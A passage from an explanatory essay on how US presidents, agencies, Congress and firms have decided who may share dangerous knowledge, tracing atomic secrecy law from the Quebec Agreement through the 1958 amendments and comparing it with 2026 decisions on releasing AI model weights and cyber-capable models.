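# Who decides when dangerous technical knowledge is shared: presidents, agencies, legislatures and firms, from nuclear secrets to AI model weights

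## What has to be decided about dangerous knowledge, and who can decide it?

Dangerous technical knowledge is information that is useful to its holder and could do great harm in other hands. The American system for controlling it dates from the Second World War, when the United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and from a 1946 Act that put atomic information under federal law. Since then presidents, federal agencies, Congress and private firms have shared the power to decide who may have such knowledge, on terms that have changed several times. In 2026 the question came up again for artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI models had become so good at breaking into computers that their makers and the government hesitated to let everyone use them.

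The classic example is the design of a nuclear weapon, which US law classes as Restricted Data. The definition in the Energy Department's *Restricted Data*, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. It also covers the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies no matter who worked the information out, which gives rise to the doctrine that such data are "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone creates them, even outside government.

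The newer example is an AI model's weights, a computer file of the numbers the model learned in training. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Governments worry most about the weights of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, for 27 years. The model also wrote many of the exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system, without human steering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the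 evidence and agreed that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code. Software owners can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so a rule that keeps the model from attackers can easily keep it from defenders too.

### Five decisions

An argument about "sharing" knowledge of this sort usually has five decisions tangled up in it.

- Is the knowledge secret? Someone has to decide whether the law protects it at all, and how strictly.
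- Who at home may hold it? Anthropic let eleven other organisations, and more than 40 further ones that build or maintain critical software, use Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan a general release.
- Which foreigners may have it? They include allied governments and customers abroad, and also people already in the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.
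- May anyone publish it? Publication hands the knowledge to everybody, at home and abroad, including people whom no official would have approved one by one.
- Can anyone withdraw access later? The answer depends less on law than on what exactly the recipient received.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same piece of information. Section 2162 of *Title 42* of the US Code lets the Energy and Defense Departments remove information on the military use of atomic weapons from the Restricted Data category and protect it as ordinary defence information. More people at home can then work with it, but it still cannot legally be shared with another country without a formal agreement. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general rules for classified information, a leak does not declassify a document, even if it is on the internet. A firm can also sell the use of a model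 worldwide while closely guarding its weights.

### Why some sharing is final

Nobody can recall a weapon design once an outsider has a copy. The recipient can copy it again, memorise it or pass it on, and the original owner has no way of knowing. The rules on reclassification in Executive Order 13526 reflect this difficulty. Once information has been properly released, an agency may reclassify it only if, among other conditions, the agency can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. This condition nearly rules out reclassifying anything in wide circulation.

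Model weights are like the design. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), once a developer releases weights, anyone can download, study, change and share them, and no one can recall them. A model whose weights are publicly available to download is called an open-weight model.

With hosted access, the user sends a request over the internet, the provider's computers run the model, and only the answer travels back. Because every request passes through the provider, the provider can watch for misuse, filter answers, ban a user or switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing the weights permanently removes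 these options. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after it is downloaded, but someone with the weights can often undo it easily.

Even hosted access is only partly revocable. Cutting off a user prevents further help, but the user keeps any answers already received, such as an exploit the model wrote. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if a public chatbot will produce controlled information on request.

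AISI still lists several reasons to publish weights. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and count on a version that no provider can alter or retire, and some safety research needs the weights. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company gave selected security partners supervised access during that time, and acknowledged that after publication it could not control how people used or modified the model. The delay was short for an irreversible step, and no American office had a say in the release.

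That last fact limits what any American decision about weights can achieve. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.3 came closer still on a test of building complete exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, succeeding in 50 of 410 attempts against 56 for Mythos Preview, as Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Keeping weights secret seems at present to give defenders some months. That may be valuable if they use the time to repair software, but it is far less time than officials used to nuclear secrets might expect.

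### Four holders of power

The president can act fastest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, a president can issue an executive order without waiting for Congress to legislate or for an agency to make rules. The president can also settle disputes between departments, which no department can do on its own.

An agency has people who understand the subject, either on staff or as outside advisers. When Z.ai published an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its own assessment 22 days later. CAISI (2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released in February. Few members of Congress, and few if any presidents, could have made that assessment themselves.

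Congress controls federal spending, and it can pass laws that bind everyone, including the president, and stay in force when a new president takes office.

A firm has the technology, knows what it has made before any official does, and runs the computers. Its decision about who gets access stands until someone with legal authority intervenes. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations first used Mythos Preview.

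Control is centralised when one person or office decides who may have the knowledge, and delegated when that decision passes to an agency, a committee or a firm, usually within set limits. Under Executive Order 13526, the president and vice president hold the power to classify, which may be delegated only in writing, to named officials or positions, and only as far as the system needs. Delegation can also happen because nobody has made a decision. Just Security argued that the government had in effect left AI companies to work out which of their models' answers the export rules cover.

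It is easy to confuse delegation with a requirement for several consents. A president who lets a hundred officials classify documents has created a hundred people who can each act alone. A law that requires two departments to agree before either publishes has created two gatekeepers, a gatekeeper being anyone whose consent the sharing needs. More deciders may make release easier or harder, depending on whether one yes is enough. (Whether several gatekeepers make fewer mistakes than one is a separate problem, with some mathematics to it.)

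### The instruments

Each holder acts through legal or practical instruments, and these differ most in who can take them back.

| Instrument | Who can create it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers | Congress, by another statute; the courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| Executive order | The president | The same or a later president; Congress, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated; the courts, if the president lacked the power |
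| Classification | The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority | The official who classified the information, or that official's successor or supervisor; a panel, on appeal |
| Export licence | The department in charge of the item: Commerce, State or Energy | The same department; Congress, by changing the law |
| Agreement with a foreign state | The executive and the other government, within any limits that Congress has set | Either government, as the terms allow |
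| Contract | The parties to it | The parties, by consent or as the terms allow |
| Voluntary commitment | The firm | The firm |

A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a successor can generally revoke it. President Joe Biden issued his main order on AI safety in October 2023, and his successor revoked it on Inauguration Day in January 2025. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Congress can also cancel the effect of some orders, but a president will usually veto a bill that does so, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

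Executive Order 13526 allows classification only of information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. AI model weights that a company trains for itself, with its own money, therefore do not qualify merely because they are dangerous. This limit does not apply to Restricted Data, which is defined by statute.

Export controls apply to private firms. The Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls exports of defence technology. Commerce can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Both departments exempt information that is already public, since controlling it would be futile, though they define "public" differently.

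Congress has set the terms on which the executive may share nuclear knowledge with other states. *International cooperation*, section 2164 of Title 42, lets the president authorise the sharing of Restricted Data on subjects such as civilian reactors and the production of nuclear material. This generally requires a formal agreement first, called a Section 123 agreement after its place in the Atomic Energy Act, and information on the design or fabrication of weapons may never be shared through this civil route. Ending an agreement stops future exchanges, but the other country keeps what it has learned.

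Contracts and voluntary commitments cover much of what statutes do not. A government standards agency made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It can be hard for outsiders to judge how voluntary a commitment is. In June 2026 OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a "short-term step", as The National reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). No published legal order compelled OpenAI to do so, but a competitor had just received an export letter, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

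### Approving, blocking and being told

Three questions help show who held power in a particular case: who could approve the sharing, who could block it, and who had to be told. Being told matters because even a committee with no vote on the sharing can hold hearings, cut a budget or raise the alarm if it learns of the plan in time.

Section 2162, for example, requires the Energy and Defense Departments to jointly approve the publication of data on the military use of atomic weapons. Either department can hold up publication until the president decides. The section calls for the president's decision only if the departments disagree, so the president may have no part in ordinary cases.

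The answers are quite different under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several other officials, but they cannot veto the decision. The firm approves the release, and the order gives nobody the power to block it. The order asks firms to give the government up to 30 days' early access and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. It imposes no duty to report to Congress. In August officials told leading AI companies at a closed meeting that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests,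 sources say*. The programme's rules were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models they covered and who had been able to read them.

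## How did Congress take control of atomic secrets in 1946?

During the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt decided, with a handful of advisers, who could know about the atomic bomb project. His most far-reaching decision was to share the project with Britain. On August 19, 1943, he and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which pooled the two countries' scientists and resources. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against anyone else, or give third parties information about it, without the other's consent. The agreement also let the president set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war.

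Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange information fully. Information about the design and running of large plants was more sensitive and could be exchanged only under separate arrangements approved by a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian.

The Quebec Agreement gave a foreign government a veto over American use of the bomb, but Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). A few members did know about the bomb project. The executive hid the project's budget requests among those of several agencies, and the chairmen of four congressional committees passed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of how Congress once oversaw atomic energy.

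Even the executive branch had trouble keeping track of what it had promised. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the agreement, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. In 1947 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal was still asking whether the "alleged" agreement on the bomb bound the United States. The answer, according to a State Department record, was that the government admitted the wartime agreements were valid but had never taken a firm position on whether they still applied.

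The executive also decided by itself what to publish. In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released a book-length account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, had commissioned it, and President Harry Truman approved its release after hearing a few advisers. The Quebec Agreement required British consent, which British officials gave after some hesitation, but nobody asked Congress for its consent. The Smyth Report explained the physics and the general methods of producing plutonium and enriched uranium, but left out the design of the bombs. It informed the public and showed the project's scientists what they could now discuss. A Russian translation appeared within months.

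### The 1946 Act

Congress replaced this arrangement with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. Truman had at first supported a War Department bill, but he privately withdrew his support because it gave the military too much power and made the head of the new agency very hard for a president to remove. The law that passed, often called the McMahon Act, came from Senator Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut.

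The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic energy under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The AEC owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant for making it, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and required inventors to report such inventions to the AEC. Government ownership made secrecy easier to enforce because almost nobody outside the government and its contractors ran a plant whose details they could reveal.

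The information clause created the category of Restricted Data, defining it in much the same terms as the later definition. Data left the category only if the AEC determined that publication would not harm the common defence and security. The born-secret doctrine, which Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls "born classified", goes back to this clause. A later section discusses whether this can bind a private person who worked everything out alone. Before an AEC contractor or licensee could let anyone see Restricted Data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate that person and the AEC had to approve their access.

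The penalties depended on the discloser's state of mind. Someone who passed on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States, or give an advantage to any foreign nation, including Britain, faced up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rose to 20 years if they intended either result. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only for intent to injure the United States, and only if the jury recommended it.

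The Act also barred the AEC from exchanging information with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" existed against its destructive uses. A treaty the Senate approved or an agreement Congress approved could override the Act only if it came later, so Roosevelt's earlier promises to Churchill had no force against it.

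The bar on exchanges mentioned only industrial uses. Data on weapons were covered instead by the criminal penalties and the AEC's general duty to protect the common defence and security. It is hard to believe that Congress wanted weapon data to be shared more freely than data on power stations. But the wording left officials some room to argue that a particular exchange served American security, and they made that argument in 1948.

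Under the Act, the AEC could release data within the United States if it found them safe to publish. No official could approve sharing industrial information abroad until Congress had acted by joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution but could no longer loosen the rule on his own. The AEC's commissioners soon quarrelled over whether the rule stopped them from sending radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories.

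Others had only limited power to block AEC decisions. A Military Liaison Committee could object to decisions on military matters, including the control of weapon information. If the Secretary of War or the Navy took up the objection, the president decided. The new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, had no vote on individual decisions, but the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Congress as a whole received only a report every January and July.

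### Britain loses its partner

Cooperation with Britain was failing before the Act passed. In November 1945 Truman had signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for American help. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that American officials doubted the wisdom of helping to build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. The Americans also pointed out that the United Nations Charter might require them to register a new agreement, which would make it public. The talks broke down in April 1946. When Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested, Truman replied that the memorandum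 covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant plant designs.

The Act turned this refusal into law, but Britain still had uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. By late 1947 Britain had more than 3,000 tons, far more than it needed at the time, while the American bomb programme was short of ore.

In November 1947, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, both senior Republicans on the Joint Committee, discussed the matter with Forrestal and Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett. The senators already knew of the clause requiring British consent to use the bomb. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* is calm in tone, but it records Vandenberg saying that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe unless Lovett's aims were met. Those aims included ending the clause and moving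 most of the ore across the Atlantic. According to a State Department record, Lovett later recalled that the two senators were "very disturbed" by the clause and pressed hard to abolish it.

This time the executive consulted the Joint Committee before negotiating. Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, reported an "entirely sympathetic response". On January 7, 1948, the three governments settled on a "modus vivendi", an informal interim arrangement. It ended the Quebec Agreement and its consent clauses, gave the United States all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, and drew down the British stockpile. In return, as far as each country's laws allowed, Britain got exchanges of information in nine defined areas, including the design of natural-uranium reactors that put their heat to use.

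*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (Lovett, 1948), the draft of what Lovett told the Joint Committee, states the bargain plainly: "We stand to learn more than we give." Lovett explained that this kind of arrangement did not need the Senate's approval, and he hoped to have the paper read aloud or passed around so that members would not need to keep copies. The committee had no formal power over the deal, but it had been told in time, and Vandenberg had influence over aid that Britain badly needed. Together, these came close to a veto.

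The United States shared less than Britain had hoped. In July 1948 the AEC reported that staff who had visited England thought the British plutonium programme was heading towards weapons, and it asked what this meant for further cooperation. By spring 1949 the ore agreement was running out. The State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) proposed new talks with Britain and Canada. It advised officials to consult congressional leaders and work out whether Congress would have to act formally.

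Truman put the idea of fuller sharing to a group of those leaders at Blair House on July 14, 1949. Somebody tipped off the press. Notes of the next morning's cabinet meeting (Truman Library, *Cabinet Meeting, July 15, 1949*, 1949) show that Truman suspected Hickenlooper and was discouraged that people brought into such discussions then talked about them. Within days, two Republican senators, William Knowland and Eugene Millikin, had offered to resign from the Joint Committee. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, noted the offers in *Memo of Telephone Conversation* (1949) after hearing of them from McMahon, who thought that resigning over a disagreement was juvenile.

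Acheson returned to the committee on July 27 with a presidential statement on how the administration would proceed. Most members were satisfied with the procedure, according to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949). Hickenlooper accepted it too, but said the sharing itself would be illegal and that any plan to give away American secrets was "offensive". Truman announced the next day that the talks would involve no commitments and that he would consult Congress.

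The talks went ahead that autumn, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. They were still unfinished when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs on February 2, 1950. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had worked on the American bomb as a member of the British team, and confessed to giving its secrets to the Soviet Union. His arrest ended the plan for a fuller partnership.

### The 1951 amendment

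Congress first relaxed the foreign bar in *Public Law 235* (1951), which became law on October 30, 1951. The amendment let the AEC make specific arrangements to give another nation Restricted Data on refining and treating uranium and other source materials, developing reactors, producing fissionable material, and related research. All five commissioners had to agree that an arrangement would substantially promote the common defence and security and would not endanger it. There were five further conditions:

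- The arrangement could not include data on the design or fabrication of atomic weapons.
- The recipient could not be a nation that threatened the security of the United States.
- The AEC had to limit the data as tightly as the purpose allowed, and to judge the recipient's security standards adequate.
- The National Security Council had to advise the president in writing. The president then had to sign a finding that the exchange would help American security substantially and would not endanger it. The president had to consider specifically how sensitive the data were and how well the recipient would protect them.
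- The AEC had to keep the Joint Committee fully informed for 30 days before completing the arrangement. Days when either house had adjourned for more than three days did not count.

The five commissioners and the president could therefore each stop an exchange. Eight years earlier, the Quebec Agreement had needed only one American signature. Congress probably added the requirement to judge foreign security standards partly because of Fuchs, whom the Americans had admitted to the project on British assurances. The United States could not share weapon designs with Britain until Congress changed the law again in 1958.

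### Would Congress have written a looser law?

Churchill said McMahon told him in 1952 that there would have been no Act if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. If so, Roosevelt's secrecy ended the partnership with Britain that it was meant to protect. The remark deserves some weight because McMahon wrote the law. But it reached the public through Churchill, who had good reason to repeat it, and McMahon died in July 1952.

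The drafting history slightly supports the claim. McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Congress dropped this distinction for reasons unrelated to Britain's rights. According to Quist, the two kinds of information proved hard to separate, and news of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946. Congress then cared much more about tight control than about spreading knowledge.

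The senators' actions after they learned of the promises count against the claim. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper tried to cancel them. The committee had known about the promises for well over a year when the 1949 plan led to two offers of resignation. If Congress had known in 1946, it could easily have written a clause repudiating the Quebec Agreement by name.

A looser law might not have helped Britain much. Truman knew of the wartime agreements and still refused to hand over plant designs in April 1946, more than three months before the Act became law. It seems plausible that a Congress with all the facts would have made some small exception for a wartime ally, perhaps for basic research or for work that Britain had contributed. It seems unlikely that Congress would have allowed everything Britain wanted, and even then the president would have had to be willing to share it.

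### How the Joint Committee became so powerful

The 1951 amendment gave the committee 30 days' notice to object, but the AEC could lawfully proceed over its objections. In practice the AEC seldom wanted to, because the committee could act against it in other ways. The Congressional Research Service counts the notice requirement as a legislative veto, although that term means a power of Congress to block an executive act by its own vote.

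The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write legislation, a power no other permanent joint committee of Congress has had in modern times. Most can only study and report. Every bill mainly about atomic energy, in either house, went to the Joint Committee. It sent the same report to both houses, so they usually began from the same text. If they still disagreed, members of the Joint Committee made up the conference that settled the differences. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual bills authorising the Atomic Energy Commission's work needed a conference.

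The Joint Committee also had information that other members of Congress did not. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed as well, and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. The committee could classify its own documents, and it averaged about 20 staff when the general limit for a standing committee was ten. Congress's control of atomic secrets was therefore exercised mostly by the committee's 18 members, and their colleagues had little means of checking them.

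The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, then gradually gained more control over the AEC. From 1954 the AEC needed legislation written by the committee to authorise new construction and acquiring land, and by 1963 it needed such legislation for everything it did. Later amendments also required the executive to submit agreements for cooperation with other countries to the committee. The committee's Senate members held the hearings on nominees to the AEC. They agreed to confirm John McCone, who succeeded Lewis Strauss as chairman in 1958, only after he assured them that he would run the agency as they wished. Strauss had angered them by withholding information because he said his advice to the president was confidential.

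All this made the committee a strong overseer, but it was also an advocate for more nuclear power and more nuclear weapons, and for years its members pushed a cautious AEC to expand. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that it had become unclear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Symington was shocked by the committee's deference to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

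The criticism seems fair, at least on reactor safety. A committee with the same information and goals as the AEC was unlikely to notice when both were wrong. As worries about safety, waste and the spread of weapons grew in the 1970s, other committees took over parts of the Joint Committee's work. Congress passed a law in 1974 abolishing the AEC, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The House and Senate abolished the Joint Committee on August 5, 1977, and its jurisdiction passed to several ordinary committees, none of which could write a bill for both houses.

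## How did the United States come to share weapon designs with Britain?

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1952, after nearly six years of work with little American help. Dwight Eisenhower became president three months later. He thought the 1946 Act was unreasonably strict towards America's NATO allies and wanted Congress to amend it. According to Andrew Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Britain at first gained little from Eisenhower's sympathy, partly because his atomic adviser, Lewis Strauss, was consistently more cautious. Congress loosened the law in 1954 and again in 1958.

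### Atoms for Peace and the 1954 Act

Eisenhower began by proposing to share nuclear material for civil uses. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, he called for an international agency to which the nuclear powers would contribute this material. American officials could do little for foreign reactor programmes under the existing law, so his plan more or less required a new law.

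Eisenhower then asked Congress for two main changes. One would let private companies develop atomic power in the United States. The other would let the government give military information to allies, mainly so that NATO's commanders could plan the defence of Europe. The White House said this information would cover the use and effects of atomic weapons, not their production. Eisenhower did not ask Congress in 1954 to allow the sharing of weapon designs.

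The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened two routes for sharing. One was for civil cooperation, through agreements under section 123. The president had to approve each agreement and determine in writing that it would promote the common defence and security and not put them at unreasonable risk. The text then had to spend 30 days before the Joint Committee while Congress was in session, but the committee still could not veto it. Over the next few years the United States made civil agreements with 37 nations.

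The military route was much narrower. Under section 144(b), the Defense Department could give an ally Restricted Data for making defence plans, training troops and judging what an enemy could do. The data could include a weapon's size, weight and effects, but nothing that revealed important information about the design or manufacture of its nuclear components. These agreements were also subject to a 30-day wait before taking effect.

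Britain signed a civil and a military nuclear agreement with the United States in June 1955. The military agreement covered planning and training. It excluded weapon design because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did not allow that information to be shared, as the defence minister explained to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1956).

### The submarine reactor dispute

A submarine reactor did not fit neatly into either route, because it is neither a weapon nor a civil technology. The Royal Navy badly wanted one because the American submarine Nautilus had gone to sea under nuclear power in January 1955 and did not need to surface for air. British designers were short of highly enriched uranium and had been working on a reactor core 18 feet across. They thought the American core measured 6 feet, as Jones (2021) recounts in *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion*.

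The Atomic Energy Commission approved sending military reactor information to Britain and Canada in April 1956. On June 13 the American and British governments amended their civil agreement to allow it. The foreign secretary told the Commons that the amendment covered reactors for driving naval vessels, aircraft and land vehicles (Hansard, *Civil Uses of Atomic Energy*).

The Attorney General had advised that the 1954 Act permitted all this under an agreement on civil uses. He probably relied on section 144(a), which let civil agreements cover "reactor development" without specifying the reactor's purpose.

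The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956) objected unanimously. In a secret letter of July 27, 1956, it told Eisenhower that the opinion might follow a "strict and literal legal interpretation" of the Act but that Congress had intended something else, and it asked him to suspend the arrangement until Congress could consider the matter. It did not object to sharing data on the "package power" reactor, a small plant with immediate non-military uses, and it accepted that the executive had negotiated in good faith. The committee may have felt protective of the submarine. The Congressional Research Service quotes an observer who credited the committee with saving the Nautilus project from hostile admirals.

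The letter had no legal force, and the executive went ahead, apparently after about a year. In June 1957 a British technical mission visited the United States at the invitation of Admiral Hyman Rickover. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the two governments had agreed by July on detailed arrangements for sending Britain information on submarine propulsion. They had also agreed on the transfer of information about Calder Hall, Britain's first nuclear power station. The minister denied that one was given in exchange for the other.

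It is unclear whether the committee ever changed its mind. In May 1958 the Federation of American Scientists (1958) reported that members of Congress were still citing the submarine data as evidence that the president and the AEC already acted too independently. Congress closed the gap that summer by changing "reactor development" in section 144(a) to "civilian reactor development", according to notes to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. The executive had got its way on the submarine, but it had lost some of Congress's trust just before it needed Congress for something much larger.

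### From Sputnik to a bill

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch suggested that Soviet rockets could soon carry warheads to American cities. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister and a wartime friend of President Eisenhower's, saw an opportunity to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. "What are we going to do about these Russians?" he asked in a letter to Eisenhower. He arrived in Washington for talks within three weeks of the launch.

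Eisenhower and Macmillan issued the *Declaration of Common Purpose by the President and the Prime Minister* (1957) on October 25. In it Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act "as may be necessary and desirable" for close collaboration between scientists of the two countries and other friendly nations. He was promising less than Roosevelt, who had promised Churchill the collaboration itself. Eisenhower also set up a joint group under Strauss and his British counterpart, Sir Edwin Plowden, to plan what to do if Congress agreed.

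The administration's proposals reached Congress in January 1958. They would have let the president supply allies with weapon blueprints, nuclear material for bombs, non-nuclear bomb components, and delivery systems, which might include submarines. Officials mainly wanted to stop Britain and the United States from duplicating each other's work. But the proposals were not limited to Britain, and this caused most of the trouble.

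Senator Clinton Anderson, a Democrat from New Mexico and a leading member of the Joint Committee, said the proposals would give other countries "do-it-yourself kits". He also complained that Congress would get only 30 days to review transfers that were going to happen anyway. Thomas Murray, a former AEC commissioner, thought the American stockpile was already sufficient on its own, and suggested limiting transfers to very small weapons. Senator John Pastore wanted each action to require Congress's approval. In contrast, an editorial in a Washington newspaper argued that the country simply had to trust the executive on this matter.

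John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, argued for the bill on the grounds that allies who could share in American weapons would largely lose the incentive to become nuclear powers themselves. He also argued that a disarmament agreement without the amendments would leave the other Western countries permanently inferior, which they would not accept. Critics feared that sharing would itself create new nuclear powers. Neither side had much evidence, since Britain was the only American ally that had built a bomb.

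The committee rewrote the bill, and Congress then adopted further safeguards that Anderson had proposed. According to the American record, Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles told Macmillan that the committee's version was satisfactory, "though not quite what we had wanted". Time was so short that British and American experts began talks before Congress had finished with the bill.

### What the 1958 amendments allowed

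Eisenhower signed *Public Law 85-479* on July 2, 1958. It granted separate permissions, some much harder to qualify for than others, instead of the general permission the administration had wanted.

| Provision | What the president could authorise | Special condition |
|---|---|---|
| Section 91(c)(1) | Transfer of non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons | The ally has made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons |
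| Section 91(c)(1) | Transfer of other secret non-nuclear parts of weapon systems | The transfer does not add significantly to the ally's ability to design or make atomic weapons |
| Section 91(c)(2) and (3) | Transfer of military reactors, and of nuclear material for them | None |
| Section 91(c)(4) | Transfer of nuclear material for atomic weapons | Substantial progress, and the ally needs the material to improve its weapon capability |
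| Section 144(b) | Information, including some design information, for planning, training, assessing enemies and building compatible delivery systems | None |
| Section 144(c)(1) | Exchange of Restricted Data on atomic weapons | Substantial progress, and the ally needs the data to improve its weapon capability |
| Section 144(c)(2) | Exchange of Restricted Data on military reactors | None |

In every case the president also had to determine that the cooperation would promote the common defence and security without unreasonable risk. None of the clauses allowed the transfer of a complete weapon or its nuclear components. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, Ramey, the committee's executive director, quotes Anderson as saying that officials had assured the committee of this "time after time".

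Ramey also describes the new veto. Under section 123(d), a military agreement had to wait for 60 days while Congress was in session, and could not take effect if both houses passed a concurrent resolution against it. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president, so Eisenhower could not have stopped one. (The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.) Some House members asked how they could judge agreements whose details were secret. Members of the Joint Committee promised to report as fully as security would permit, but most members of Congress would still have to rely on the committee's account when they voted.

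The law does not define "substantial progress". The committee's report on the bill called for much more than a few successful tests. A country was expected to be able to make a variety of weapons independently, with its own laboratories, factories and test site. In July 1958, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the bill's supporters had made clear in the Senate debate that only Britain qualified at the time. Britain had been making atomic bombs for more than five years and in April had set off what was reportedly its fifth hydrogen bomb in twelve months, whereas France had not yet tested any nuclear weapon.

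Congress wrote a general test into the law instead of naming Britain, although the debate was about Britain. A general test was more tactful towards other allies and allowed another country to qualify later. It also allowed a later administration to interpret the words loosely, as some critics complained. Anderson extended the test to the non-nuclear parts of weapons because he feared that a country could otherwise get most of a bomb from the United States and add the rest itself.

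The test makes sense if the main danger is the spread of weapons to new countries. Designs given to a country that already makes hydrogen bombs may improve its arsenal, but they cannot turn it into a nuclear power. However, the test could also encourage an ambitious government to build its own bombs. Dulles had wanted to give allies a reason not to build them, but the law offered the best secrets only to an ally that had already done so. The test did not apply to submarine reactors, so the later argument over giving one to France was about other matters.

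### The Mutual Defence Agreement

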